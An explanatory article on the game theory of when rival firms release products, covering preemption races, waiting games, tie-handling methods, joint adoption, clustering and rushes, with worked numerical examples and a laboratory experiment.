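# Strategic timing of product releases in technology races with shared deadlines

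## The release decision as a game

Two firms developing rival products must each decide when to stop improving and testing their product and release it. The best date for one firm depends on the date the other picks, so economists study the decision with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A date that neither firm controls, such as a trade fair or the start of the Christmas season, often matters to both.

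Suppose a phone maker has a working handset. Two more months of testing would reveal faults that buyers will otherwise find, and would give the engineers time to improve the camera. But the firm would have no sales from the handset during that time, and a rival has a similar one nearly ready. If the rival releases first, some buyers will choose its handset and stay with that brand. *Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013) uses this dilemma as its illustration, with Apple and Samsung as the firms. The leader may build up loyal customers and a network of related products, while the second firm may bring out a better phone, possibly at a lower cost.

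A firm with no rival would only have to weigh quality against delay. The longer it develops the product, the higher its profits once sales begin, but the later sales begin (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, *Better Late Than Early*, 1993). A firm with a rival must also consider market share. It loses share by delaying if buyers stick with the first product they try, but it can gain share if they compare the two and take the better one. Most of the disagreement between models of release timing comes from different assumptions about which way buyers behave.

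### Strategies and payoffs

In a stopping game, each player decides only when to act and cannot undo the act. Here the act is releasing a product. In Smirnov and Wait's version, two firms can each release once, each sees the other's release immediately, and both know in advance what each would earn for every pair of release dates.

A pure stopping game models only the timing of a release. Firms also choose prices and features, and they can patch a product after selling it, but the game includes these choices only through the payoffs. In *Timing Games*, Kováč and Schmidt (2026) report on a framework in which players choose both an action and its timing. They find that the stronger firm often leads, but that the order may reverse when a firm has the chance to keep its rival out of the market.

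A strategy is a complete plan that specifies whether the firm will release or hold at every date it might reach without having released, given anything it might have seen by then. For example, "Release on 1 June, or six weeks after the rival if the rival releases earlier" is a strategy. A date alone is a complete strategy only if the firm cannot see its rival's move or cannot react to it. A firm may also choose the date at random, with fixed probabilities, so that its rival cannot predict it. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy.

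An equilibrium is a pair of strategies such that neither firm could earn more by changing its strategy while the other keeps its own. Where firms can see each other move, most models use a stricter condition called subgame-perfect equilibrium. The two strategies must be best replies to each other from every date onwards, including dates the game would never reach if both firms kept to their plans. This rules out bluffs, such as a phone maker's threat to release an unfinished handset the day after any launch by its rival. If, after the rival's launch, the phone maker would earn more by finishing the handset, the threat cannot be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

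Once one firm has released, the other has no race left to run. It faces a one-firm problem, the best date at which to follow, and that problem can go first in the analysis. The whole game then reduces to three functions of the date t of the first release, which Steg (2018), in *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, defines along these lines:

- the leader payoff L(t), what a firm earns if it releases first at date t and its rival then responds as well as it can;
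- the follower payoff F(t), what a firm earns if its rival releases first at date t and it then picks its own best later date;
- the joint-release payoff M(t), what each firm earns if both release at date t.

L(t) therefore already accounts for the follower's response. In Dutta and colleagues' model, quality grows at a steady rate and the follower always does best to release a fixed interval after the leader, so the leader's release time t determines both firms' payoffs. The leader earns monopoly profits during the interval, then the profits of the lower-quality firm in a duopoly. The follower earns the profits of the higher-quality firm, discounted because they start later.

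The joint-release payoff is more of a modelling choice than the other two. Smirnov and Wait, like Dutta and colleagues, rule out ties by having chance pick one firm if both try to release at the same moment, after which the other can reconsider. Other models let both releases go ahead and assign a payoff to the tie. Laraki, Solan and Vieille (2003), in *Continuous-time Games of Timing*, point out that results for races to be first are sensitive to this payoff. They discuss a game in which two players can grab a dollar. A player who grabs it alone gets 1 and the other gets 0, but if both grab at once, each loses 1. When the players can move only at discrete moments, the only symmetric equilibrium has each of them grab with probability ½ every time, and each has an expected payoff of 0. If they split the dollar in a tie instead, neither would have a reason to wait.

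### Preemption games and waiting games

The ranking of the three payoffs distinguishes two classes of stopping game. In a preemption game, each firm would like to wait but cares more about moving before its rival. In a waiting game, or war of attrition, each firm prefers that the other go first.

| | Preemption game | Waiting game |
|---|---|---|
| Leading or following | L(t) > F(t) | F(t) > L(t) |
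| The better role or a tie | L(t) > M(t) | F(t) > M(t) |
| Leader payoff as time passes | rises over the dates in contention | falls |
| What each firm would like | a later release, if it could still be first | to let the rival go first |

Hendricks and Wilson (1992), in *Equilibrium in Preemption Games with Complete Information*, describe preemption games as ones in which firms have an incentive to move early even though they would prefer the outcome in which they wait. The classic illustration is a variant of the dollar game in which the pot grows by one unit each period. Both players want a bigger pot, but each wants to be the one who takes it. Early work on such games dealt with duels, in which two gunmen approach each other and each can improve his aim by waiting but risks being shot first. Park and Smith (2008), in *Caller Number Five and related timing games*, trace the study of duels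 to a 1949 conference held by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

The waiting game came from biology, where John Maynard Smith modelled two animals fighting over a carcass in 1974. Fighting harms both, and the first to give up loses. The conditions in the right-hand column come from *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988). A player who expects the other to move prefers to wait, and a player who has to go first prefers to do so sooner. The same preferences can arise with a new product when the first firm has to teach buyers what the product is for and the second sells to buyers who already know. *Innovation timing games* (Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube, 2005) uses "waiting game" for innovation races in which the second mover has the advantage.

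During a race, the advantage can shift between launching first and launching second. Laraki and colleagues note that firms racing to introduce a new technology have a motive to be first but also a motive to wait, because the product improves. Steg lets the advantage switch back and forth between the first and second mover, even at random. It is safer to assume that the better position depends on the date. Two firms with barely working prototypes may each hope that the other will launch first and fail publicly, but a year later both may be racing to launch first.

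With more than two firms, a firm can also release between the first and the last. Park and Smith's motivating example is a radio station that gives concert tickets to the seventy-seventh caller, so nobody wants to call first or last. They suggest that entry into a new market can work the same way, since the firms just behind the pioneer often do best.

### An example with numbers

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) gives a small example of the payoffs. The paper is a March 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed and is labelled "preliminary and incomplete". The products in the example are AI systems, and quality stands for everything that further work adds, including extra training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). The same algebra would apply equally well to other products, such as phones.

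Two firms start at date 0. A product that a firm releases at date t has quality

q(t) = 1 − e^(−γt),

which climbs quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. The number γ sets the speed. Each firm discounts profits at rate r, so a unit of profit at date t is worth e^(−rt) at date 0. Write

g(t) = e^(−rt)(1 − e^(−γt))

for the value of the whole market to a release at t. The first firm to release gets a fraction α of that value, the first-mover share, with α somewhere between ½ and 1. The second firm gets 1 − α of the value at its own release date, and if they tie, each gets half.

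Now take a firm with no rival to fear. It picks the date at which g(t) is highest, its stand-alone date. To find the peak, set the slope of g to zero:

γe^(−γt) − r(1 − e^(−γt)) = 0.

The first term is the gain in quality from waiting a moment longer, and the second is the loss from putting off the profits. Rearranging gives e^(γt) = (γ + r)/r, and so

t = (1/γ) ln((γ + r)/r).

Qi's baseline has γ = 1, r = 0.1 and α = 0.7. The stand-alone date is then ln(11), or about 2.40. Quality at that date is 10/11, about 91% of its maximum, and g is about 0.715.

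The curve is fairly flat near its peak. A lone firm would lose less than 2 per cent of the maximum value by releasing at date 2 or date 3, but about a fifth by releasing at date 1. Market share does not affect where the peak lies. A firm certain to get 30 per cent of the market whatever it did would also choose 2.40, because multiplying a curve by a constant does not move its highest point.

That last fact settles how a follower behaves. If the rival has released before 2.40, the follower's share is fixed at 1 − α and it has nobody left to beat, so it waits until 2.40. If the rival released later than that, the follower gains nothing by waiting and releases straight afterwards. The three payoffs are therefore:

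- L(t) = αg(t);
- F(t) = (1 − α)g(2.40) for t before 2.40, and (1 − α)g(t) from then on;
- M(t) = ½g(t).

At date 1, a firm that leads earns 0.40, firms that tie earn 0.29 each, and a firm that follows earns 0.21, so both firms would rather lead. At date 0, the product is worthless and both would rather follow. Their preference therefore switches from following to leading at some date in between, and the race depends on when that switch occurs.

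With γ = 1, one unit of time is how long the product takes to get about 63 per cent of the way to full quality. If that is a year, r = 0.1 is a discount rate of roughly 10 per cent a year, and the lone firm waits almost two years and five months. If it is a month, the firm discounts profits by about a tenth every month, which is very impatient but might be justified in a market that rivals or newer technology will soon overtake. Qi has not fitted the numbers to data and lists calibration as future work. The numbers help show how the payoffs relate to one another, but they are not forecasts for any industry.

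The strongest assumption is that market shares depend only on the order of release. A firm that releases an hour before its rival gets 70 per cent of the market, the same as it would with a year's lead, and a follower with a much better product still gets 30 per cent. In Dutta and colleagues' model, by contrast, both firms' profits depend on the quality gap, and a patient follower can end up with more than the leader. In Qi's model, the leader also gets no extra profit for the time it has the market to itself. The preprint's general assumptions require a positive quality at date 0, but the formula above makes it zero. This smaller slip does no harm in the example, because no firm would want to release a worthless product.

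### Dates that bind every rival

In Qi's example, the curve g(t) continues smoothly forever, and the only dates that matter to a firm are its own release date and its rival's. Other dates matter in many markets. In one of Smirnov and Wait's examples, the market lasts only until a fixed date T, so a firm that enters at t has T − t left in which to sell. They also note that payoffs can jump partway through a race, for instance when phone app developers arrive or leave, making the handset more or less attractive regardless of which firm makes it.

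A shared deadline is a date, fixed or random, at which the payoff from releasing changes for every rival at once. There are four kinds:

- A latest date is one after which a release earns less or nothing. Builders who want to repair a school have to hand in their bids by noon on the closing day.
- An earliest date is one before which no firm may release, or none would gain by it. Bookshops that have agreed to a publisher's embargo may not sell a new novel before publication day.
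- A demand peak is a date around which buyers spend most, with some sales on either side. Toy makers have December.
- An unknown end is a moment, which nobody can foresee, at which the market closes or loses its value. People who sell umbrellas on the street do business until the rain stops.

The same day can be a different kind of date for different products. For example, Christmas is a demand peak for toys but the latest date for selling Christmas trees.

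## Racing to be first and waiting to be second

In Qi's example, the first firm to release gets 70 per cent of the market, and a firm with no rival would release at date 2.40. If a firm with a rival planned to release at that date, it would earn 0.501, and the rival, releasing straight afterwards, would earn 0.215. The rival would do better to release slightly before 2.40, because it would take the 70 per cent itself and lose almost nothing in quality. But the first firm would anticipate this and release slightly earlier still, and so on back towards date 0.

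In 1985, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole worked out where this undercutting stops. Their model is about firms adopting a new technology, but the same argument applies to product releases. *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (Steg, 2016) restates it. Each firm has a reason to undercut the other as long as the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. At the preemption date, competition has reduced the leader's payoff to the level of the follower's, so neither firm gains by going any earlier.

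### The example solved

The follower waits until 2.40 and earns 0.3 × 0.715 = 0.215, whichever earlier date the leader chose. The preemption date is therefore the date at which

0.7g(t) = 0.215, or g(t) = 0.307.

There is no simple formula for t, but trying a few dates gives an approximate value. The leader payoff is 0.400 at date 1, 0.262 at date 0.5, 0.222 at date 0.4 and 0.176 at date 0.3. It equals 0.215 when t is about 0.38, at which point the product has reached only 32 per cent of full quality.

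Before 0.38, each firm would earn more by following than by leading, so neither wants to release first. Both would prefer to lead later than 0.38, because the leader's payoff is still rising, but a firm that waited would lose the lead to its rival and earn 0.215, the same as it would earn by leading at 0.38. If both released at 0.38, each would earn only 0.153. So one firm releases at 0.38 and the other waits until 2.40. An outsider sees only these two widely spaced releases, because the undercutting takes place in the firms' planning.

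The same steps work for any first-mover share α. The preemption date is the early date at which g(t) equals (1 − α)/α times 0.715.

| First-mover share | Leader's date | Quality at that date | Payoff to each firm | Payoff to each if both released then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 51% | 0.286 | 0.238 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 32% | 0.215 | 0.153 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 8% | 0.072 | 0.040 |

A bigger prize for being first leaves both firms worse off. If the leader could safely wait until 2.40, the two firms together would earn 0.715. In the race, each earns (1 − α) × 0.715, so together they lose a fraction 2α − 1 of that total. The loss is 20 per cent when α is 0.6, 40 per cent when it is 0.7 and 80 per cent when it is 0.9.

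Even a tiny advantage makes the leader release much earlier. With α at 0.51, it releases at about 1.67 instead of 2.40. Because g(t) is so flat near its peak, a firm can bring its release forward a long way before the loss in value outweighs two extra percentage points of market share.

Fudenberg and Tirole proved that the payoffs are equal when there are two firms, but the result does not generally extend to more firms. They also found that two firms can sometimes avoid the race by adopting together at a late date, if going first offers little gain.

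### Firms that fix their dates in advance

*On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981), published four years before Fudenberg and Tirole's paper, studied two firms deciding when to adopt a cost-reducing technology. A firm that adopts first can take profits from its rival, but a firm that waits may pay less for the technology. In the model, as described in Hoppe's survey *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (2002), each firm must commit to an adoption date at date 0. Because the firm cannot change that date later, being able to see what its rival does makes no difference.

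Although the firms are identical, they choose different adoption dates, and the first to adopt earns more. *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) shows that firms still adopt one after another when there are infinitely many of them. The argument requires only that the technology is worth less to a firm when more of its rivals already have it.

A numerical example shows the difference between the two models. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (Steg, 2016) uses the same numbers to plot the payoff curves of Fudenberg and Tirole's model. The unit of time is arbitrary and is taken here to be a year. The technology costs 1 at date 0, and its price falls continuously at 8 per cent a year. The interest rate is 2 per cent. A firm earns nothing before it adopts, 0.03 a year while it is the only adopter, and 0.012 a year once both have adopted.

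A firm that waits a year saves 2 per cent of the price in interest and 8 per cent in price cuts, or 10 per cent in total. It should adopt when that saving has fallen to the profit it loses by waiting. The second adopter reaches this point after 26.5 years, when the price is 0.12, and a firm that is sure of adopting first reaches it after about 15 years, when the price is 0.30.

If the firms commit to dates in advance, they choose these dates. The first adopter's profits, minus the price of the technology, are worth 0.358 at date 0, and the second adopter's are worth 0.283. If the second adopter switched to a date just before year 15, its rival would still adopt in year 15. The second adopter would then have a very short monopoly and pay a high price for the technology, so its net profits would be worth only about 0.22.

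If the firms can react to each other, the switch becomes attractive. Steg points out that a firm that sees its rival adopt early will postpone its own adoption, whereas Reinganum's firms cannot change their dates. The early adopter can now expect a monopoly until year 26.5, so each firm tries to adopt before the other. This makes the first adoption happen earlier, at about year 7, when the technology still costs 0.56. Each firm ends up with 0.283.

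The second adoption takes place in year 26.5 in both models, but the first comes earlier when the firms race, which makes the gap between the two dates longer. Because both models produce a gap, a gap alone does not show that the firms raced. Judging whether the first adoption is too early requires knowing when a firm without a rival would have adopted.

Reinganum's result also depends on how profits respond to a short lead. In her model, a firm that adopts a day before its rival gains one day of extra profit, whereas in Qi's example a short lead gains the firm 40 per cent of the market. If a firm in Qi's example knew its rival's release date and knew that it was fixed, it would want to release just before that date, unless the date was earlier than 0.38.

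### Why ties are hard to model

The argument for the preemption date has a gap. At 0.38, a firm is willing to release only if its rival would otherwise release immediately afterwards. The rival must not also release at 0.38, since a tie is the worst result for both. If firms could release only at nine o'clock each morning, one could release on Monday because the other was ready to release on Tuesday. But when time is continuous, no moment comes immediately after 0.38.

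The obvious repair is to let the rival release at random, with some probability per unit of time from 0.38 onwards. The risk of losing the lead then has to be just large enough to offset the rise in the leader payoff. As Steg explains, this requires a rate of at least

L′(t) / (L(t) − F(t)),

where L′(t) is the slope of the leader payoff. The trouble is that L(t) − F(t) is zero at the preemption date and tiny just after it. In the example, the rate has to be about 100 per unit of time at a distance of 0.01 from the preemption date, and about 1,000 at a distance of 0.001. Rates that rise this fast leave no chance that the rival holds out for any time at all. It would have to release at 0.38 with certainty, which brings back the tie.

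Fudenberg and Tirole's solution is to treat each instant as if it contained an endless series of rounds. In each round, a firm releases with probability p. If neither firm releases, they play another round at the same date. A firm that always holds back will sooner or later see its rival release, so holding back is worth F(t). Releasing is worth M(t) if the rival releases in the same round and L(t) if it does not. For a firm to be willing to randomise, the two options must be worth the same:

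pM(t) + (1 − p)L(t) = F(t), and so p = (L(t) − F(t)) / (L(t) − M(t)).

Suppose that both firms in Qi's example have somehow reached date 0.5 without releasing. The leader payoff is then 0.262, the follower payoff 0.215 and the joint-release payoff 0.187, which makes p about 0.63. The probability of a tie is p/(2 − p), or 46 per cent. Each firm's expected payoff is still only 0.215, because the risk of a tie offsets the gain from leading. At dates closer to 0.38, p and the probability of a tie both shrink towards zero. One firm still releases eventually, because the number of rounds is unlimited, and each firm is equally likely to lead.

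These strategies are unusual, and for thirty years nobody formally tied them to games in which firms move at separate moments, until Steg did. He lets the firms act only at the points of a time grid and shows that each grid has exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium in which both firms use the same strategy. As the grid gets finer, the outcome of this equilibrium approaches Fudenberg and Tirole's. In some other equilibria, the firms take turns being the one who would release next, and the outcome can depend on the grid and on whose turn comes first.

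Dutta and colleagues use a simpler rule, in which chance picks the leader in a tie. They defend it on the grounds that a decision to launch takes a slightly unpredictable time to carry out, so exact ties should not occur. Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, object that the danger of investing at the same time is one of the main features of such races, and that picking the leader at random removes this danger by assumption. They extend Fudenberg and Tirole's method to firms whose payoffs depend on chance events.

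In Qi's example, the choice of method hardly matters at 0.38, because either way one firm leads and both earn 0.215. It matters if the firms get past that date. At 0.5, for instance, a coin toss would give each firm an expected 0.238 instead of 0.215. The difference could be larger for real launches, where two firms can easily commit to the same week before either learns of the other's plan.

### When the second firm does better

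So far, the follower has earned no more than the leader, but it can earn more if its later product is good enough to win buyers over. In the model of Dutta and colleagues, where quality keeps improving, the leader's payoff starts below the follower's and crosses it at most once. The leader's payoff peaks at the date a firm would choose if it had to lead but no rival could release before it.

If the curves cross before the peak, a firm that waits for the peak will lose the lead, and the result is the race described above. If they cross after the peak, each firm would still rather follow when the peak arrives, so neither has a reason to release early just to be first. The leader can therefore release at its best date and keep all the profits of its temporary monopoly. The other firm goes on developing, releases a better product later and earns more than the leader. Dutta and colleagues call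 this a maturation equilibrium.

Dutta and colleagues give an example in which buyers differ in how much they value quality. They show that a maturation equilibrium exists only if these differences are large enough. When the differences are large, a basic product and an advanced one appeal to different people and compete less on price, which helps both firms and makes following more attractive.

How wide is that? Write k for a/b and δ for the discount rate. From their formulas for prices and profits, the two payoffs cross when quality is

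4(1 − k²) / (3(e − 1)δ),

and the leader payoff peaks when quality is

(1/δ)(1 − 4(1 − 2k)² / (9(e − 1))).

The crossing comes after the peak only if k is below about 0.034, which means the keenest buyers must value quality at least about thirty times as much as the least keen. Even if a is zero, the follower earns only 3 or 4 per cent more than the leader. The example also assumes that every buyer purchases one of the two products, which is implausible for people who barely care about quality. It proves that a follower can earn more than the leader, but it is a weak reason to expect this in any particular market.

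Hoppe and Lehmann-Grube find a second-mover advantage under much broader conditions. They distinguish between process innovation, where waiting lowers the cost of making a product, and product innovation, where waiting improves the product itself. With process innovation, the firms in their model play a waiting game however much research and development costs. With product innovation, they do so only if research and development is expensive. In both cases, the advantage of going second grows as those costs rise. Qi's example omits development costs, so it cannot capture this effect. A firm may also wait so that it can learn from its rival's release how well the technology works.

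In a waiting game between identical firms, either could go first, and theory does not settle which. When an established firm faces a newcomer, Dutta and colleagues argue that the established firm can end up going first, even though its new product would eat into the sales of its old one. Because it has those sales to protect, its best date for leading is later than the newcomer's. The newcomer can therefore let its own date pass. The established firm then knows that the newcomer intends to follow, and goes first itself.

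### Irregular payoffs and unequal firms

*Blocking entry in a timing game with asymmetric players* (Smirnov and Wait, 2018) gives a single rule that covers both the race and the waiting game when the firms are identical and the follower payoff never rises as the leader's date gets later. The rule uses the lower of the leader and follower payoffs at each date. The first release comes at the earliest date when this lower payoff reaches its maximum.

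In Qi's example, the leader payoff is the lower of the two payoffs until 0.38. After that, the follower payoff is lower, staying at 0.215 until 2.40 and then falling. The lower payoff therefore first reaches its maximum at 0.38, as before. In a maturation equilibrium, the leader payoff peaks while it is still the lower of the two, so the rule gives the time of that peak.

The rule can fail if the follower payoff rises and falls. In an example from Smirnov and Wait's earlier paper, production gets cheaper over time and buyers become attached to the first product they use. The leader ends up with half the market if its rival enters at once, 70 per cent if the rival enters one unit of time later, and 82 per cent if the rival enters two units later. Unlike in Qi's example, a longer lead brings a larger share. Both payoffs rise and fall over time here, and when they do, the game can have several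 equilibria with different dates of first entry. Sometimes both firms prefer the same equilibrium, but to reach it, each must still expect the other to play it.

When firms differ, one may want to lead while the other is happy to follow, which leaves little conflict over timing. Smirnov and Wait describe a less comfortable case, which they call blocking. For example, suppose firm A can earn 5 by launching a phone in March with an old operating system, or 8 by launching in September with a new one. The old system becomes more dated between those dates, so a launch in May would earn A only 4. If A follows its rival, B, it earns 3. B will launch in June and would gain nothing by launching sooner.

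A cannot get the 8, because B will be first. It could launch in May, just ahead of B, as in an ordinary race, but it does better to launch in March. Because B threatens to launch in June, A launches six months earlier than it otherwise would, two months earlier than it needed to beat B, and the worse system reaches the market. Smirnov and Wait also warn that a subsidy or tax break may have unexpected effects when firms differ, because a change in payoffs that would bring the first release forward with identical firms may delay it with unequal ones.

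Matros, Smirnov and Wait (2026), in *General timing games with multiple players*, allow any number of unequal firms and identify conditions under which the familiar preemption and second-mover outcomes still occur. But they find that even some games between two firms have no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning no pair of definite plans that are best replies to each other. In such a market, knowing every payoff would not be enough to work out a definite launch date for each firm.

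### A laboratory test

Arriving at a date such as 0.38 takes a lot of reasoning, and people may not reason that far. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008), in *Preemption Games*, tested this on 72 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The students watched a line on a screen that showed the value of an investment. The value started at 50, moved up or down by 3 per cent five times a second, and tended to rise. The round could end without warning at any step, and the chance to invest would end with it. Rounds were set to last about half a minute on average in some sessions and just over a minute in others.

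Each student had a private cost between 50 and 80 and could invest by pressing the space bar once the value exceeded that cost. The profit was the value minus the cost. The 45 rounds began and ended with students playing alone, for 20 rounds in total. In the 25 rounds in between, they played in groups of three that changed every round. Only the first in each group to invest earned anything, and students did not learn whether a rival had invested until the round was over.

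Because the value moves at random, the theory predicts the value at which people should invest, not the date. A student with a cost of 60 who plays alone should wait for a value of about 90 in the shorter rounds and 108 in the longer ones. With two rivals, the same student should invest at about 67 in both kinds of round, because the threat of losing everything to a rival makes the reasons for waiting almost irrelevant.

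The students came close to this. Across all costs, the median value at which they invested was 66 or 67 when they had rivals. When they played alone, it was about 80 in the shorter rounds and 87 in the longer ones, a clear difference. The length of the rounds had no detectable effect on students with rivals. The student with the lowest cost won about 80 per cent of the time, so the most efficient firm usually got the market, as one would hope. The 2010 published version confirms these main results.

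Other results fit less well. Students who played alone mostly invested at values well below those predicted, so some of the hurry in the experiment had nothing to do with rivals. In the groups of three, students with higher costs should have accepted a smaller profit margin, by about one point for every three points of extra cost. Most of the data suggest that they instead aimed for roughly the same margin whatever their cost. This mistake cost them little, since in simulations the best fixed margin earned within a cent a round of the full equilibrium strategy.

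The students also became more aggressive with practice. They began with margins of about 7 or 8 points, almost exactly the equilibrium for people who use a fixed margin. They then cut their margins by 0.1 to 0.2 points a round, or 3 to 5 points over the 25 rounds. If firms behave the same way, experience would make them release even earlier than the theory predicts.

The experiment supports the claim that rivals bring investment forward, but it leaves much of Fudenberg and Tirole's theory untested. Losers got nothing, so the experiment could not test whether the leader's payoff falls to the follower's. Players also could not react to a rival's move, because they did not see it in time. Anderson and colleagues deliberately left out groups of two, and they suspect that pairs might try to collude, as they have in other laboratory markets. The stakes were also small, with the average student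 taking home $19.56. A firm with years of work in a product might think harder before giving up most of its margin, or its shareholders might be just as impatient as the students.

There is also laboratory evidence on waiting games, though it concerns leaving a market rather than entering one. In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) had people play 3,800 games in which rivals in an overcrowded market each hoped the other would quit. The less efficient firm tended to be the one that left, and it left close to when the theory predicts.

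## When rivals release together

The race and the waiting game both leave a gap between the first release and the second. Firms can also bunch, releasing on the same or nearly the same date, even when no trade fair or holiday season favors that date. Several kinds of payoffs lead firms to bunch, but it can also happen for reasons unrelated to strategy.

### Holding back together

A firm that launches a new product often takes sales from its own old product as well as its rival's, and the rival soon responds with a new product too. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) shows that if a firm gains little enough by moving first, both firms can wait and adopt together at a late date.

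A modified version of the earlier technology adoption example shows how this works. The technology's price and the interest rate stay the same, but each firm now already sells an older product, so it earns something before it adopts. Yearly profits are as follows.

| Who has adopted | A firm's yearly profit |
|---|---|
| Neither firm | 0.030 |
| This firm only | 0.045 |
| The rival only | 0.022 |
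| Both firms | 0.034 |

Once both firms have adopted, each earns 0.034 a year from the new product but gives up the 0.030 it earned from the old one, so the technology is worth only 0.004 a year to each. If they could agree on a date, they would wait until about year 40, when the price has fallen to 0.04. At date 0, this plan is worth 0.072 more to each firm than never adopting.

A firm that adopted before its rival would do best to do so in about year 24, at a price of 0.15. Its profit would rise by 0.015 a year, but only until the rival adopted. The rival's profit would drop to 0.022, so it would then gain 0.012 a year by adopting, and would do so in year 26.5 instead of year 40. A lead of less than three years does not make up for the higher price. The early adopter would gain only 0.050, so neither firm adopts early.

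Late joint adoption is possible if the highest joint-release payoff M(t) is at least as large as the highest leader payoff L(t). In the example, this condition fails once a lone adopter earns more than about 0.052 a year. Steg makes the same comparison for firms whose profits fluctuate randomly, and finds that when the condition holds, both firms do better by waiting than by racing.

The race is still an equilibrium. If each firm expects the other to race, one adopts in about year 12 and the other in year 26.5, and both end up 0.031 worse off than if nobody had invented the technology. Joint adoption at any date from about year 27 to year 40 is also an equilibrium. As Smirnov and Wait recount, Fudenberg and Tirole also found a range of possible joint dates, and argued that firms would settle on the one best for both. That is plausible for two firms that know each other's business well, but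 less so if each suspects the other of preparing a launch.

Waiting together works only because the rival can respond if a firm adopts early. If the rival had committed to adopting in year 40, a firm could adopt alone in year 24, keep its lead for 16 years and gain 0.127. In Reinganum's model, firms commit to their dates in advance, so they adopt one after another.

An unpredictable market can make joint adoption more likely, because a firm that waits learns more about demand before investing. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* describes two firms that can invest repeatedly in a growing market. In this model, joint adoption is the only equilibrium if demand is volatile enough or the market's average growth rate is close to the risk-free interest rate.

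### A race among the followers

With three or more firms, bunching can occur even if none has an old product to protect. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) studies firms that each make one investment, such as entering a market. The cost of investing falls over time, and each new entrant lowers the profits of the firms already there. Until a firm invests, its earnings don't depend on how many rivals have invested, which rules out late joint adoption.

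In one example, the investment costs 20,000 at date 0, the cost falls at 24 per cent a year and the interest rate is 10 per cent. A firm earns 440 a year while it is alone in the market, 300 with one rival and 150 with two. Working backwards from the last firm to invest gives the date when each firm invests.

The third firm has no rivals left to race, so it invests once the saving from waiting another year, here 34 per cent of the cost, has fallen to the 150 it would lose by waiting. This happens at date 15.9.

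When two firms have yet to invest, each would like to be second, because the second firm earns 300 a year until date 15.9. They compete to invest earlier until being second is worth no more than being third, which brings the second investment forward to date 11.0.

The first firm also has to invest by 11.0. After that date every firm would rather be second than third, so if all three planned to wait longer, one would be tempted to invest sooner. A firm would have to invest before 11.0 to have the market to itself for a while, but just before then, waiting saves about 488 a year, more than the 440 a firm earns alone in the market. No firm wants to invest earlier, so the first two invest together at 11.0.

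The outcome depends on how much a firm earns when it shares the market with one other firm. The following dates come from the same formulas, with the other profits unchanged.

| Yearly profit with two firms | First investment | Second investment | Third investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 10.5 | 12.4 | 15.9 |
| 280 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 15.9 |
| 300 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 15.9 |

At 240, being second is less attractive, so firms compete less for it. The second investment comes later, and the first firm has the market to itself for long enough to make being first worth competing for. At 300, firms race so hard to be second that they have no reason to race to be first.

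In general, two successive investments coincide exactly when the later one would take place no later than the stand-alone date for the earlier one. The stand-alone date is the date a firm would choose if it could keep the earlier position's profit forever. It is 11.4 for a firm earning 440. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler also show that it is sufficient for the yearly profit after the later investment to be close enough to the yearly profit after the earlier one.

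Larger groups can form in the same way. In an example with five firms, each firm earns 340 a year when one firm is in the market, 320 when there are two, 280 when there are four and 270 when there are five. If each earns 300 when there are three, all five invest on separate dates. If that figure is 308, the second and third firms invest together, and if it is 316, the first three do. The last firm always invests alone, unless the market is too small for every firm to make a profit.

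Firms make these joint investments because they have nothing to gain by waiting. None happens by accident, because the model breaks ties the same way as that of Dutta and colleagues.

Rivals that enter together may therefore still harm each other, but their timing shows that the harm is below some limit. An economist who knew the costs and saw two firms enter at 11.0 and a third at 15.9 could work out that a firm alone in the market would earn between 300 and about 488 a year.

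### Best to be neither first nor last

In Park and Smith's radio example, the prize goes to a caller in the middle. A version with three firms can be solved by hand. The second firm to release earns 1 and the others earn nothing. Firms that release together share the rewards for the places they fill. Waiting reduces a firm's earnings, and no firm can see whether the others have released.

Since no firm wants to release first, they all start by waiting, and each may release at a random moment. If each of its two rivals has already released with probability g, a firm that releases now comes second with probability 2g(1 − g). This probability rises at first, which compensates the firms for waiting. It would peak at g = ½, but when g reaches ¼, all the remaining firms release simultaneously.

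At that point, a firm is indifferent between joining the rush and releasing just before it. A firm that releases just before the rush comes second with probability 2 × ¼ × ¾, or ⅜. A firm that joins the rush meets both rivals there with probability 9/16, and can then expect a third of the prize. It meets only one rival there with probability 6/16, and can then expect half. Its expected share of the prize is therefore also ⅜. At least two of the three firms release in the rush 84 per cent of the time.

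Park and Smith prove that in such games the rush always starts before the reward for going alone has peaked. Other equilibria can also exist. In the example, all three firms may release at the start, because a firm that waited while the others released would come last. Park and Smith suggest film release dates as an application, since studios have to choose them well in advance.

In this example, firms only lose by waiting. In *Greed, Fear, and Rushes*, Park and Smith (2009) add a benefit to waiting by letting the value of a release rise over time before it falls. They multiply this value by a rank factor v(x), where x is the fraction of firms that have already released. The rank factor also rises and then falls as x grows, and its average is 1. They assume so many firms that no single one affects the outcome.

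A rush has to occur in this setting. If the firms released one by one, every date they used would have to give the same payoff, so the rank factor v(x) would have to rise while the value of a release was falling, and fall while that value was rising. The earliest firms are on the rising part of v(x), so they would have to release after the value had peaked. The latest firms are on the falling part, so they would have to release before the peak. This is impossible, so some firms must release together. Anderson, Smith and Park (2017), in *Rushes in Large Timing Games*, prove that every equilibrium contains a rush under more general assumptions about how time and rank affect payoffs.

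Two conditions determine when the rush comes:

- Firms are fearful if v(0) is greater than 1, so that the very first firm does better than average. The rush comes before the peak, and the remaining firms release gradually until the peak.
- Firms are greedy if v(1) is greater than 1, so that the very last firm does better than average. Firms start to release gradually at the peak, and the rush comes later.

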